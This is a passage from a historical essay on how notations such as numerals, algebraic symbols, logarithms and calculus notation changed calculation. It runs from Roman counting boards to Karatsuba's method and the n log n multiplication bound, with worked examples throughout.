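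The paper contains no experiment, and the nearest thing to a test of this conclusion counts somewhat against it. In 1882 Paul Tannery, a historian of mathematics, reported that after practice, calculating with Greek numerals took him little longer than with modern ones. De Cruz and colleagues, who repeat his report, regret that he gave no details. He was one man, and he had learned modern arithmetic first. Still, his experience suggests that practice can make up for much of what the numerals do not show. A trained reader presumably sees nu as "five tens" without thinking, much as a reader of Arabic numerals sees "5" as five.

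### The counting board

The pencil-and-paper comparison is a little unfair to the Romans, because they rarely calculated that way. Roman pupils used an abacus or a counting board with dried beans instead of writing their sums down, the University of Reading's organisers explain in *Ancient Roman teaching methods help modern school children learn maths* (2017). People around the Mediterranean also calculated on their fingers, using some fingers of one hand for ones, others for tens, and the other hand for hundreds and thousands.

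On the usual European counting board, as Whitman describes it, each line stood for a power of ten, and a counter in the space between two lines stood for five times the value of the lower line. People calculated on the board and recorded the answer in Roman numerals, which they could read directly off the counters. The number 176, or CLXXVI, took six counters, one for each sign of the numeral. A counter's position gave its value, and an empty line needed no counter, so the board had place value, and in effect a zero, centuries before most Europeans wrote either.

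A user can multiply on such a board without knowing a multiplication table. In 56 × 72, for example, three counters worth 50, 5 and 1 represent 56.

1. Fifty is half of a hundred. Halve 72 to get 36, and lay it out as if the hundreds line were the ones line. That is 3,600.
2. Five is half of ten. Lay out 36 again, as if the tens line were the ones line. That is 360.
3. Lay out 72 as it is.

The board now holds fifteen counters. The user exchanges two fifties for a hundred, which brings the number of hundred counters to five. The user then exchanges those five for a second five-hundred counter, and the two five-hundred counters for a thousand. The nine counters left represent MMMMXXXII. The user has halved one number and made three exchanges.

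Such a tool can be fast in trained hands. In November 1946, the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus and an electric calculator. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a clerk in the savings bureau of the postal ministry, used the abacus and beat Private Thomas Wood of the US Army, who used the calculator. Matsuzaki won by four points to one, losing only the multiplication. The Japanese abacus is a close relative of the Roman board, and Zhang and Norman group them together because both work in tens with fives as a subdivision.

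This was one contest between two people, and Matsuzaki was exceptionally skilled, so the result does not show that an ordinary Roman clerk was as quick. But it makes it hard to argue that people without written place value lacked the means to calculate fast.

### Why Europeans changed

If the board worked so well, we need to explain why people gave it up. Stephen Chrisomalis, an anthropologist who has compared more than 100 numeral systems from the past 5,000 years, thinks the usual explanation is wrong. In *The Comparative History of Numerical Notation* (2003), he argues that people used most numeral systems only to record and communicate numbers, and computed by other means. If he is right, it is a mistake to judge Roman numerals by how well they suit multiplication, because people did not use them for that. He also objects to scholars who infer that modern numerals are the best because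 nearly everyone uses them, and cites a later paper by Zhang and Norman as an example. He thinks positional numerals are especially useful to administrative and scientific institutions, and that they spread because societies with such institutions came to dominate others.

Chrisomalis's point about recording holds for Roman numerals, but less well for the Babylonian and early Chinese place-value systems, which according to Chemla developed alongside methods of multiplying. The change in Europe may still have made arithmetic more efficient. Chrisomalis accepts that some systems are more efficient than others for mathematical tasks, but he asks for evidence. Schlimm and Neth's counts are evidence in favour of Arabic numerals for pencil-and-paper multiplication.

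But a merchant in 1400 had to choose between two sets of equipment, which the economist Whitman describes as Roman numerals with a counting board and Arabic numerals with pen and paper. A board lasted for decades and counting on fingers was free, while parchment, made from animal skins, was expensive. Papermaking did not become widespread in Europe until the 15th century. On this account, anyone who already had a board and knew how to use it had good reason to keep using it with Roman numerals until paper was cheap, although Whitman allows that some people may have kept to Roman numerals for longer than made sense.

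For the final shift, Whitman cites a later book by Chrisomalis, who attributes it to printing and literacy. New readers learned arithmetic from printed textbooks that taught Arabic numerals, and by the 16th century there were enough of these readers that everyone else had to know the numerals too. After that, people would have had a reason to switch even if the new numerals had been no better than the old ones.

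Written calculation did bring at least one improvement, because it left a record that could be checked. When someone multiplying 56 by 72 on a counting board reaches 4,032, the intermediate results 3,600 and 360 are gone, and the only way to check the answer is to repeat the calculation. On paper the rows 112 and 3,920 are still there, and a partner or an auditor can find the mistake. This is clearly useful to a merchant house with branches in several cities. The improvement came from paper, however, and someone multiplying on paper in Roman numerals would also have had a record, though with fifteen products to check instead of four. Working in ink also meant that every false start left an ugly erasure, so according to PIMS pupils had to follow strict procedures, which have made arithmetic unpleasant for many people ever since.

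### How large the leap was

Judging by simulated steps, Arabic numerals cut the work of multiplying on paper to between a seventh and a quarter of what it had been. That is a large saving for someone who multiplies all day, but it falls short of the change Kay and Victor describe, from a feat for geniuses to a task for children. Compared with the counting board, Arabic numerals may have saved little or no time, but they gave the user a record of the work.

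Schooling must account for much of the rest. De Cruz and colleagues cite a claim that an average Western teenager today is far better with numbers than an educated adult in antiquity. Even if this is true, the teenager has had both the new numerals and about ten years of lessons, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Cases where people had only one of the two are more useful.

Roman schoolboys learned arithmetic without Hindu-Arabic numerals. In the *Art of Poetry*, Horace complains that they spend their time on long sums, and he has a teacher ask a boy what is left when a twelfth is taken from five twelfths. The boy answers that it is a third. Horace expected his readers to recognise arithmetic as ordinary schoolwork, more than a thousand years before Fibonacci, though he was writing satire and his example is a subtraction, not a multiplication of large numbers. Pupils at the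 University of Reading's Roman classroom days did multiplication, division and compound interest with Roman numerals, but they had all learned modern arithmetic first.

Arabic numerals had been standard in England for decades by July 1662, but Samuel Pepys did not know his multiplication table. He was 29, had a degree from Cambridge and held a senior post in the administration of the English navy. He could have learned the table at eight if his school had taught it. Instead he hired a ship's mate to teach him. He wrote in his diary that he got up at four in the morning to practise it, and that the table was all the trouble he had with arithmetic.

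These cases weaken the first step of the argument that began with Kay's story, because ordinary Romans could multiply if they had a board and a teacher. They also complicate the third step. In the same few centuries that the written form of numbers changed, paper became cheap, printers sold textbooks and towns opened schools, and any of these could explain part of the improvement. The fourth step still holds if it covers teaching as well as notation. Medieval Europeans were held back mostly by a lack of teaching, and their numerals mattered less than the popular story suggests.

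## Logarithms, algebraic symbols and the calculus, 1545–1911

Between 1545 and 1700, some of the best-taught mathematicians in Europe made three more changes of representation. They began to write equations with letters, to multiply by adding numbers from a table, and to calculate rates of change by fixed rules. Better teaching explains much of why ordinary Europeans learned to multiply, but it explains less about these changes because the people who made them were already so well taught.

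### A cube and six things

In 1545 Girolamo Cardano, a physician in Milan, published rules for solving cubic equations, in which the highest power of the unknown is its cube. He credited the first rule to Scipione del Ferro of Bologna, who had found it about thirty years earlier. Niccolò Tartaglia of Brescia also found it and told Cardano the rule but not the proof, which Cardano then worked out "with great difficulty".

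Cardano had no letter for the unknown and called it the "thing". One of his problems is a cube and six things equal to twenty. In the translation that David Eugene Smith edited, *From Source Book in Mathematics*, his rule amounts to this:

1. Take a third of the number of things, which is 2, and cube it to get 8.
2. Take half of twenty, which is 10, and square it to get 100.
3. Add the two to get 108, and take the square root.
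4. Add 10 to this root, and separately subtract 10 from it.
5. Take the cube root of each result, and subtract the smaller from the larger.

Cardano leaves the solution of x³ + 6x = 20 as the cube root of (√108 + 10) minus the cube root of (√108 − 10). This expression equals exactly 2, which satisfies the equation because 8 + 12 = 20.

Anyone who can take roots can follow this recipe, but the proof is harder to follow. Cardano takes two cubes whose volumes differ by 20 and whose sides multiply to 2, then cuts up the larger one to show that the difference between the sides is the unknown "thing". The reader has to follow a page of phrases such as "three times CB times the square of AB" while remembering which line is which. Branson explains in *Solving the Cubic with Cardano* that Cardano treated the cube geometrically because he wrote before algebraic symbolism was invented.

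In modern symbols the problem is x³ + 6x = 20, and the proof takes four lines:

1. Let x = u − v. Multiplying out the cube gives x³ = u³ − v³ − 3uvx, so x³ + 3uvx = u³ − v³.
2. This matches the problem if uv = 2 and u³ − v³ = 20.
3. Then u³ and v³ are two numbers that differ by 20 and have the product 8.
4. Solving a quadratic equation gives u³ = √108 + 10 and v³ = √108 − 10.

The idea is the same as Cardano's, with u and v as the sides of his two cubes. The symbols make it much easier to check.

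Algebraic symbols also make some mistakes easier to avoid. Tartaglia gave Cardano the rule for solving cubic equations in verse. Katscher, in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*, translates the poem and notes that one line literally describes a third of the cube of the number of things (the coefficient of x), where the rule needs the cube of a third. For x³ + 6x = 20, that gives 72 instead of 8, and the final answer is about 1.39 instead of 2. The two are hard to confuse when written as p³/3 and (p/3)³.

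### What letters added

In 1591 François Viète, a French lawyer, began using letters for the known numbers in a problem as well as the unknown ones. In 1637 René Descartes used letters from the start of the alphabet for known quantities and letters from the end for unknown ones, which is still the custom.

Cardano's rule in words was already general in that it works for any number of things. But he did not allow negative numbers of things, so "a cube equal to things and a number" was a separate problem with its own rule. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) quotes that rule, which swaps the first rule's additions and subtractions. Algebraists had long divided equations into types this way. Brückler (2023), in *Cardano, kubne jednadžbe i kompleksni brojevi*, lists the types up to the third degree, including three for quadratics with all their terms: x² + bx = c, x² + c = bx and x²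 = bx + c.

Once letters can stand for negative numbers too, x³ + px = q covers all the cubics without a square term, and one formula solves them:

x = ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) + q/2) − ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) − q/2)

With p = 6 and q = 20 this is Cardano's answer. Leonhard Euler's textbook chapter *Of the Rule of Cardano, or of Scipione del Ferro* solves x³ = 6x + 40 by substituting p = −6 and q = 40 into a lettered formula, which gives x = 4. Viète and Descartes had used letters only for positive numbers. Jan Hudde, a Dutch mathematician, was among the first to drop that restriction, in the 1650s.

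A person writing with letters has one type of equation per degree, so the saving grows with the degree. If instead every coefficient has to be positive and the equation has a constant term, there are 4 types of quadratic, 14 of cubic, 46 of fourth-degree equation and 146 of fifth-degree equation. Cardano gave thirteen of the cubics a chapter each (the fourteenth, a cube equal to a number, needs only a cube root). He could convert some types into others, so these counts overstate the work.

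Descartes also used equations to do geometry, for example to find where a straight line crosses a circle. In today's notation, a circle of radius 5 around the origin is x² + y² = 25, and a line might be y = x + 1. Substituting the second equation into the first and simplifying gives x² + x − 12 = 0, so x is 3 or −4, and the crossings are at (3, 4) and (−4, −3). This requires no drawing, and the same steps work for curves that are difficult to draw. Letters also removed a limit of pictures, which can show the second power as a square and the third as a cube but have no solid for the fourth.

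### Multiplying by adding

Cardano's rule ends in roots, which are slow to work out by hand, and astronomers had even more slow calculation to do. Charles Hutton, an English mathematician, writes in *History of Logarithms* that they multiplied and divided very long numbers from tables of sines and tangents, and that this labour led many people to look for a shortcut. They mainly wanted to replace multiplication with addition.

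Archimedes had already done this for the series 1, 10, 100 and so on, but his rule does not cover numbers between the terms, such as 4,637. Logarithms cover those numbers too. The logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, that of 10,000 is 4, and that of 4,637 is 3.66624 to five places. To multiply two numbers, one adds their logarithms and looks up the number whose logarithm is the sum.

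John Napier, a Scottish landowner, published the first table of logarithms in 1614. *John Napier and Henry Briggs at the Threshold* (2022) sets out his definition, which used motion rather than powers. One point moves at a steady speed while another slows down in proportion to the distance it still has to travel. His logarithm of 1 was not 0, so products needed a correction. Henry Briggs, a professor of geometry in London, visited him in 1615 and 1616, and they agreed on a version based on ten. *A reconstruction of the tables of Briggs’ Arithmetica logarithmica (1624)* (Roegel, 2011) dates Briggs's first decimal table to 1617 and his first extensive one to 1624.

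To multiply 4,637 by 8,291 with a five-place table:

1. Look up 4,637 and find 3.66624.
2. Look up 8,291 and find 3.91861.
3. Add them to get 7.58485.
4. Look for .58485 among the logarithms. The entry for 3844 is .58478 and the one for 3845 is .58490, so the digits are about 38446.
5. The 7 before the point means that the product has eight digits, so it is about 38,446,000.

Long multiplication needs sixteen products of single digits, with carrying, and then the sum of four rows:

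4,637 + 417,330 + 927,400 + 37,096,000 = 38,445,367

This answer is exact. The answer from logarithms is off by 633, less than 0.002 per cent. An error that small would rarely have mattered to an astronomer, because few measurements were that accurate, but a banker could not have closed his books with it.

For numbers as short as these, the time saved is modest, since finding the right page also takes time. The advantage is clearer with roots, because one takes a cube root by dividing the logarithm by three. The first cube root in Cardano's answer is that of 20.392. Its logarithm is 1.30946, a third of that is 0.43649, and the corresponding number in the table is 2.732. Subtracting the other cube root, 0.732, gives the answer, 2.

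### Who did the work

Someone had to calculate the tables first. Biographers usually say that Napier spent about twenty years on his. Briggs started from 10 and took 54 successive square roots, to about thirty decimal places. Each square root halves the logarithm, and after 54 of them the number is so close to 1 that its logarithm is practically proportional to its excess over 1. He used this proportionality to find the logarithms of prime numbers, then added those to get the logarithms of other numbers. For example, the logarithm of 6 is the logarithm of 2 plus the logarithm of 3.

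Briggs's *Arithmetica logarithmica* (1624) contains the logarithms of 30,000 numbers to fourteen decimal places, according to the Mathematical Association of America. That is 420,000 decimal digits, in a book that a library record lists as 300 pages long. The table covers the numbers up to 20,000 and from 90,000 to 100,000. Adriaen Vlacq, a Dutch publisher, filled the gap in 1628, to ten places.

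Suppose, using invented figures, that each entry took twenty minutes to compute and each use of the table saved five. The table would then have saved as much time as it took to make after 120,000 multiplications, which two hundred people doing two a day would reach in less than a year. Every use after that would be a net saving, and later users did not need to know how Briggs had computed the entries.

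People who used printed tables depended on the accuracy of whoever had calculated them. In the 19th century the writer Dionysius Lardner argued that the tables contained so many errors that only machines could correct them. *Automatic Computation*, a study of the machines designed by the mathematician Charles Babbage, objects that Lardner overlooked the corrections that users had gradually made over decades and sometimes centuries.

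### The chain rule in two notations

The calculus deals with rates of change and the areas under curves. Before it, mathematicians mostly found tangents and areas one kind of curve at a time. Isaac Newton worked out general rules in 1664–65 and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz in 1673–76. Hollings, in an Oxford lecture, compares their versions, which both included rules for tangents, rules for areas and the theorem that connects the two.

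They wrote these differently. Leibniz wrote dy/dx for the rate at which y changes as x changes. Newton wrote ẏ for the rate at which y changes with time, so in his notation the same quantity is ẏ/ẋ. The chain rule is for cases where y depends on u and u depends on x. Take y = (x² + 1)³, and let u stand for x² + 1:

| Step | Leibniz | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| How y changes with u | dy/du = 3u² | ẏ = 3u²u̇ |
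| How u changes with x | du/dx = 2x | u̇ = 2xẋ |
| Combine the two | dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx | put 2xẋ in place of u̇ |
| Result | dy/dx = 6x(x² + 1)² | ẏ/ẋ = 6x(x² + 1)² |

The two forms are about the same length. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, points out in its notes that Leibniz's is easier to remember because the two du's seem to cancel, as they would in ordinary fractions.

The notations differ more when a quantity depends on several others. The temperature of the air depends on both height and time, and a dot does not show which of them is changing. Oregon State University's physics textbook recommends Leibniz's notation for such problems because it identifies the variable. Leibniz could also write dⁿy/dxⁿ for a rate of change taken n times without specifying n, which is impossible with dots. In 1695 the Marquis de l'Hôpital asked him what the expression would mean if n were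 a half, and mathematicians eventually found answers.

Cancelling can mislead, however, because dy/dx stands for the derivative as a whole, though, as MathWorld's *Leibniz Notation* warns, it looks like a quotient and often behaves like one. If f depends on x and y, and both change with time, the rate of change of f is the sum of a part due to x and a part due to y. A student who cancels symbols in each part gets the whole rate twice, and so seems to prove that 1 equals 2.

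### Did the dots hold back British mathematics?

British mathematicians kept Newton's dot notation for more than a century, and the usual story is that they fell behind as a result. Dutz and Schlimm (2021), in *Babbage’s Guidelines for the Design of Mathematical Notations*, report that Babbage blamed the lack of progress partly on an ineffective notation. He had taught himself Leibniz's notation as a student. When he asked his Cambridge tutor about a difficulty in a French textbook, the tutor replied that it would not come up in the examination. Babbage and his friends John Herschel and George Peacock founded the Analytical Society to bring in the continental methods.

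Guicciardini, in *The Reception of Newton's Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe*, calls the traditional view "not altogether wrong" but says it needs revision. Brook Taylor, James Stirling, Abraham de Moivre and Colin Maclaurin all worked with Newton's methods, and continental mathematicians routinely used their symbolic results. Euler and Lagrange read Maclaurin. A reviewer on the MAA's site agrees with Guicciardini that until about 1740 British and continental mathematicians could easily read each other's work and translate Newton's dots into Leibniz's d's, although Leibniz's sign for integrals was a clear advantage.

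In a review of 1808, the Scottish mathematician John Playfair complained that someone could master everything written on mathematics in Britain and still get stuck on the first page of Euler. He thought readers could easily get over the difference in notation, but were stopped by not knowing the principles and methods that continental authors took for granted (quoted in Guicciardini, 2007, *La época del punto*). By his estimate, hardly more than a dozen people in Britain could read Laplace's great work on celestial mechanics with tolerable ease.

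Guicciardini also points to institutions. The academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg paid mathematicians to do research, while fellows of the Royal Society in London received no salary. The Society's president from the late 1770s, the botanist Joseph Banks, favoured natural history, and in 1783 he forced Hutton, the historian of logarithms, out of his post as foreign secretary. Cambridge taught mathematics mainly to train students' minds.

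Some historians now say that the decline of British mathematics in the eighteenth century is a myth, but Guicciardini has since expressed doubts about going that far. In the abstract of a talk, *Reconsidering the “decline of 18C British mathematics”* (2024), he notes that even the best recent histories mention very few British mathematicians from the second half of the century.

British mathematicians used the dots in both good decades and bad ones, which is evidence against the dots as the main cause of the decline. They may still have contributed, because from the 1740s continental mathematicians worked more and more on problems with several independent variables, such as the motion of a vibrating string, and Leibniz's notation has an advantage for such problems. The revival after 1812 does not settle the question, because the reformers imported the notation and the methods together.

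### Babbage and Whitehead on why notation helps

Babbage went on to write several papers about what makes a notation good. His main explanation was that good notation frees the reasoner's attention. In ordinary language, a reasoner has to keep the exact meaning of a word in mind while reasoning with it. An algebraic sign keeps the relevant property in view, so the reasoner can attend to how that property connects with others. Babbage thought short expressions also help, because people judge two ideas more accurately when one follows closely on the other.

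One of his examples, which Dutz and Schlimm retell, is a problem of Newton's about where two moving bodies meet. Newton used six letters for the given distances and times, and his solution was:

x = (ceg + cdh)/(cg − df)

Babbage used v and v′ for the two speeds, s for the distance between the bodies and t for the difference in starting times:

x = v(s + tv′)/(v − v′)

The two are equivalent, but a reader of the second does not have to look up what each letter means. To reduce readers' fatigue, Babbage printed specimens of logarithm tables in different inks on differently coloured papers and asked people which they preferred. He chose black on bright yellow for his own tables.

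Babbage also thought that a sign can lead to discoveries. A new sign, he wrote, "almost prescribes the path our future investigations are to follow". Mathematicians write x² for x times x, and by analogy he wrote f²(x) for applying an operation f twice. Applying f m times and then n times is the same as applying it m + n times. For this rule to hold when m or n is 0 or −1, f⁰ has to leave its object unchanged and f⁻¹ has to undo f.

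The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made a bolder version of the argument about attention in *An introduction to mathematics* (1911). He wrote that a good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work and "in effect increases the mental power of the race", and that symbols let people make steps in reasoning "almost mechanically by the eye". *A review of Alfred North Whitehead’s “Introduction to Mathematics”* (Hales, 2024) places the book close in time to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, so he had just spent years working with symbols. In a passage that jodi's *QOTD* (2018) reproduces, he compared operations of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should be kept for decisive moments. He thought civilization advances as people become able to do a greater number of important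 things without thinking about them.

Decades before Kay, Whitehead used essentially the same story about the numerals as his main example, and he overstated the case in the same way. But he also mentioned compulsory education, which later versions tend to leave out.

His psychological claims are better supported than his historical ones. People apply the chain rule by eye, and put numbers into the formula for the cubic the same way. But someone who has stopped thinking about a step may not notice when it no longer applies, as when a student "proves" that 1 equals 2.

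### Does the concept come first?

Other writers have given notation much less credit. In 1770 the English mathematician Edward Waring published a theorem about prime numbers and said it was hard to prove because there was no notation for primes. Lagrange soon proved it without one, and Carl Friedrich Gauss remarked in 1801 that such truths should be drawn from notions rather than notations.

The naturalist Buffon, who translated Newton's calculus into French, thought that people mistook new symbols for new knowledge. He called the symbols scaffolding for science and not science itself. When the mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed an extra term in the law of gravitation to make his calculations fit, Buffon replied that success in calculation did not prove the term was real. Clairaut later withdrew the term because of a more careful calculation, not because of Buffon's objection.

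The three cases in this section mostly support Gauss's view of first discoveries. Del Ferro, Tartaglia and Cardano solved the cubic in words. Napier described logarithms using the distances covered by moving points, more than twenty years before Descartes published the modern notation for powers, which makes logarithms easy to explain. Newton and Leibniz reached the same theorem in different notations. What happened after the discoveries better supports Babbage and Whitehead, because notation determined how many people could use a discovery, how quickly they could use it and, in examples such as f⁻¹, which questions they thought to ask.

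### Three kinds of gain

These cases improved human performance in different ways, and the differences matter for estimating how far present performance is from the aided limit.

Some changes of notation reduce the work by a constant factor. Multiplying in Arabic numerals takes about a seventh as many products as in Roman numerals, however long the numbers are. A patient person using the worse notation can get the same results by working longer.

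Others change how fast the effort grows with the size of the problem. In long multiplication, numbers twice as long need four times as many products. With logarithms, they need only about twice as many columns of addition:

| Digits in each number | Products, Roman numerals | Products, Arabic numerals | Columns to add, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 109 | 16 | 5 |
| 8 | about 435 | 64 | 9 |
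| 14 | about 1,333 | 196 | 15 |

The logarithms here have as many decimal places as the numbers have digits. The counts exclude lookup time and assume that a suitable table exists. Nobody could print a table with an entry for every fourteen-digit number, so users had to do extra work to calculate the values in between. Within the range of the available tables, the advantage over long multiplication grows from about three to one to about thirteen to one. This kind of gain is harder to make up for with patience, because the extra time needed keeps increasing.

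A change of representation can also let people ask questions that they could not state before, such as what half a differentiation would be, or whether a single formula solves every fifth-degree equation. Mathematicians later proved that no such formula exists. In these cases, effort before and after the change cannot be compared as a ratio, because nobody was attempting the task before.

Mathematicians can also reach new questions without letters. Cardano's rule for a cube equal to a multiple of the unknown plus a number came with a condition that excludes x³ = 15x + 4, because solving it this way requires the square root of −121. Yet 4 is a solution. In 1572, nearly twenty years before Viète introduced his letters, the Italian engineer Rafael Bombelli applied the rule anyway, treated the impossible root as a number, and got 4. Like Babbage with f⁻¹, he extended a rule beyond the cases it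 was made for.

An estimate of the aided limit made in 1500 would have been wrong by different amounts for different tasks. For multiplication on paper, an estimate based on Roman numerals would have been too low by a factor of about seven at most. For long calculations with roots and products, the error would have grown with the length of the calculation. Nobody could have made an estimate for questions like Bombelli's, because nobody had yet thought of those tasks.

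## Limits that were proved and limits that were only believed, 1824–2025

Cardano's book of 1545 also contained a method for equations of the fourth degree, which his pupil Lodovico Ferrari had found. Mathematicians then spent more than 250 years looking for a formula for the fifth degree. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel, a Norwegian in his early twenties, published a proof that there is none. (Paolo Ruffini, an Italian, had published one in 1799, but it had a gap.)

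### A formula that cannot exist

Abel's theorem shows that no single formula can solve every fifth-degree equation from its coefficients using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots, the operations Cardano's rule uses for cubics.

No such formula exists because of the ways the solutions can be ordered. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3. Its coefficients give their sum and product, which are the same in either order. The quadratic formula separates the two solutions by taking a square root, which can be positive or negative, giving (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and (5 − 1)/2 = 2. With three or four solutions, a series of roots can separate them in stages. Five solutions can be ordered in 120 ways, and Évariste Galois later showed that these orderings cannot be split into the stages required to separate the solutions with a series of roots.

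People can still solve these equations. Nobody can write the solution of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 using roots, but Newton's method can approximate it from a guess. Each round replaces the guess x with x − (x⁵ − x − 1)/(5x⁴ − 1). Starting from 1.2, three rounds give 1.169223, 1.167311 and 1.167304, the last of which is correct to six decimal places. More rounds give as many places as anyone wants. An engineer loses almost nothing, because Cardano's formula also ends in roots that someone has to approximate.

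Abel's theorem sets a limit in principle, but it rarely stops anyone from solving an equation. It also leaves some exact solutions open. The equation x⁵ = 2 can be solved with roots, and in 1858 Charles Hermite solved the general fifth-degree equation by allowing another kind of function besides roots.

### Turing's person with paper

Proving that no procedure can do something requires an exact definition of a procedure. The Cambridge mathematician Alan Turing gave one in 1936, starting from a person who calculates on squared paper. This person can take in only a few squares at a time, and can distinguish only a limited number of signs and have only a limited number of states of mind. The signs in view and the state of mind determine what the person does next.

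Turing replaced the person with an imaginary machine that has a tape divided into squares and a fixed list of instructions. This list, for example, adds one to a number in binary, the positional system with only the digits 0 and 1:

| Sign on the square | The machine writes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | moves one square left and uses this table again |
| 0 | 1 | stops |
| blank | 1 | stops |

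The machine starts at the right-hand end of 1011 (eleven), changes the two 1s there to 0s, and changes the next 0 to a 1. The tape then holds 1100 (twelve).

Turing then showed that one machine can imitate all the others. A list of instructions is a row of signs, so it can be written on a tape. He designed a fixed machine that reads another machine's list and carries out its steps. *Universality* is the ability to carry out every computation any computer can, given enough time and memory. A person who can follow the table above also has this ability, given unlimited paper and patience, though philosophers disagree over whether that means people can understand everything.

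Universality implies nothing about speed. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which take a modern laptop about a second.

Turing also proved that some questions have no procedure that answers them in every case. The best-known example, a later variant of his own, is whether a program will ever stop:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and any input, and always gives the right answer to whether the program would stop.
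2. Write a new program, called Contrary. It takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text.
3. If the checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If it stops, the checker's answer was that it would not, and if it runs for ever, the checker's answer was that it would stop.

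The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Better notation does not help, because a universal machine can work with any notation that someone can translate into signs on a tape. Turing used a result of this kind to show that no mechanical method can determine which statements are provable in logic. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier by a different method.

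Turing proved that no fixed procedure, whether a computer or a person follows it, can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop. Individual programs can be easier to judge. Anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop. A harder case is a program that tries the odd numbers in turn and stops at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program would stop. A mathematician may still settle that question, because Turing's proof does not rule out an answer for a single program.

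### A week in Moscow

In 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, believed that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fundamentally fewer steps than long multiplication, which takes n² single-digit products. According to *Lower Bounds for Multiplication via Network Coding* (Afshani, Freksen and colleagues, 2019), he arranged a seminar at Moscow State University to prove this conjecture, but within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had found a faster method. Kolmogorov presented it at the next meeting and ended the seminar.

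Karatsuba was 23. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, Kolmogorov wrote up the result himself and listed Karatsuba as the lead author, and Karatsuba learned of the paper only when the reprints arrived. The result is part of the two-page paper *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (Karatsuba and Ofman, 1962).

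His method for 56 × 72 goes like this:

1. Multiply the tens digits: 5 × 7 = 35.
2. Multiply the ones digits: 6 × 2 = 12.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: 11 × 9 = 99.
4. Subtract the first two products from the third: 99 − 35 − 12 = 52.
5. Put the parts together: 3,500 + 520 + 12 = 4,032.

Step 4 works because 11 × 9 is (5 + 6) × (7 + 2), which equals 35 + 10 + 42 + 12, the sum of all four products of the digits. Subtracting 35 and 12 leaves 10 + 42, the number of tens, which long multiplication finds with two separate products. The method needs three products instead of four, but more adding and subtracting.

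On numbers this short it is not worth the trouble. But to multiply two four-digit numbers, one can split each into two halves, and then use the same trick on each of the three products of halves. That makes nine single-digit products instead of sixteen. Every time the numbers double in length, Karatsuba's method takes three times as many products, not four times as many:

| Digits in each number | Long multiplication | Karatsuba |
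|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 64 | 27 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |

After k doublings the numbers have n = 2ᵏ digits and the method takes 3ᵏ products. Since 3 is 2 to the power 1.585, 3ᵏ is the same as n to the power 1.585. (The counts leave out the additions, and the sums in step 3 are sometimes a digit longer than the halves.)

Scientific American reports that the programming language Python uses long multiplication for shorter numbers and switches to Karatsuba's method at around 630 digits. Kolmogorov's conjecture, disproved in 1960, therefore had little to do with sums that people do by hand. Its disproof is still a problem for anyone who infers a ceiling from long experience. The main evidence for the conjecture was that nobody had found a better method in thousands of years, but hardly anyone is likely to have been looking. Karatsuba's method needs only school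 algebra, and Charles Babbage already knew the version with four products in the 19th century.

### From Karatsuba to n log n

*Multiplication* (Gashkov and Sergeev, 2020) explains that Karatsuba's method involves a change of representation. The number 56 is the value of 5x + 6 when x is 10, and 72 is the value of 7x + 2. The product of these expressions has an x² term, an x term and a constant, so three facts about it are enough to determine it. Karatsuba's three products give its value at x = 0 (6 × 2), its value at x = 1 (11 × 9) and its leading coefficient (5 × 7).

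A list of values contains the same information as a list of digits, but it is much easier to multiply because each value needs only one product. Like calculation with logarithms, the method converts the numbers, performs an easier operation, and converts the result back. Unlike multiplication with a printed table of logarithms, it gives an exact answer.

In 1963 Andrei Toom, another Moscow student, split the numbers into more than two parts. Three parts need five products instead of nine, which lowers the exponent to 1.465. More parts bring it closer to 1, but the conversions then take up more of the work. All the later records depend on the fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965. It speeds up the conversions by using specially chosen points, so that work done for one point can be reused for others.

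| Year | Method | Growth in steps | For a million digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 1960 | long multiplication | n² | 1 trillion |
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 | about 3 billion |
| 1963 | Toom, three parts | n^1.465 | about 620 million |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n | about 86 million |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n | about 20 million |

Here log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, which is about 20 when n is a million. The last column shows how the work grows, not how long a computer takes, because it leaves out constant factors, which differ greatly between methods.

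*Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) presents a method that achieves a bound Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen predicted in 1971. Martin Fürer had come very close in 2007. The new method is useless in practice, and Harvey and van der Hoeven did not try to design a practical one. Their proof spreads the digits over a grid with 1,729 dimensions. Even with two points in each dimension, that grid has more than 10⁵²⁰ points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Software for very large numbers mostly uses the method Schönhage and Strassen published in 1971.

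### What nobody has proved about multiplication

Schönhage and Strassen also conjectured that no method can multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Any method has to read all the digits, which takes about n steps, and Harvey and van der Hoeven state that no better lower bound is known for the standard kind of machine they use. So it remains possible that multiplying two long numbers is no harder than adding them.

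Some evidence supports the conjecture. A machine that must write each digit of the answer before reading the next digits of the two numbers provably needs about n log n steps. An ordinary machine may read all the digits first, so this proof does not cover it.

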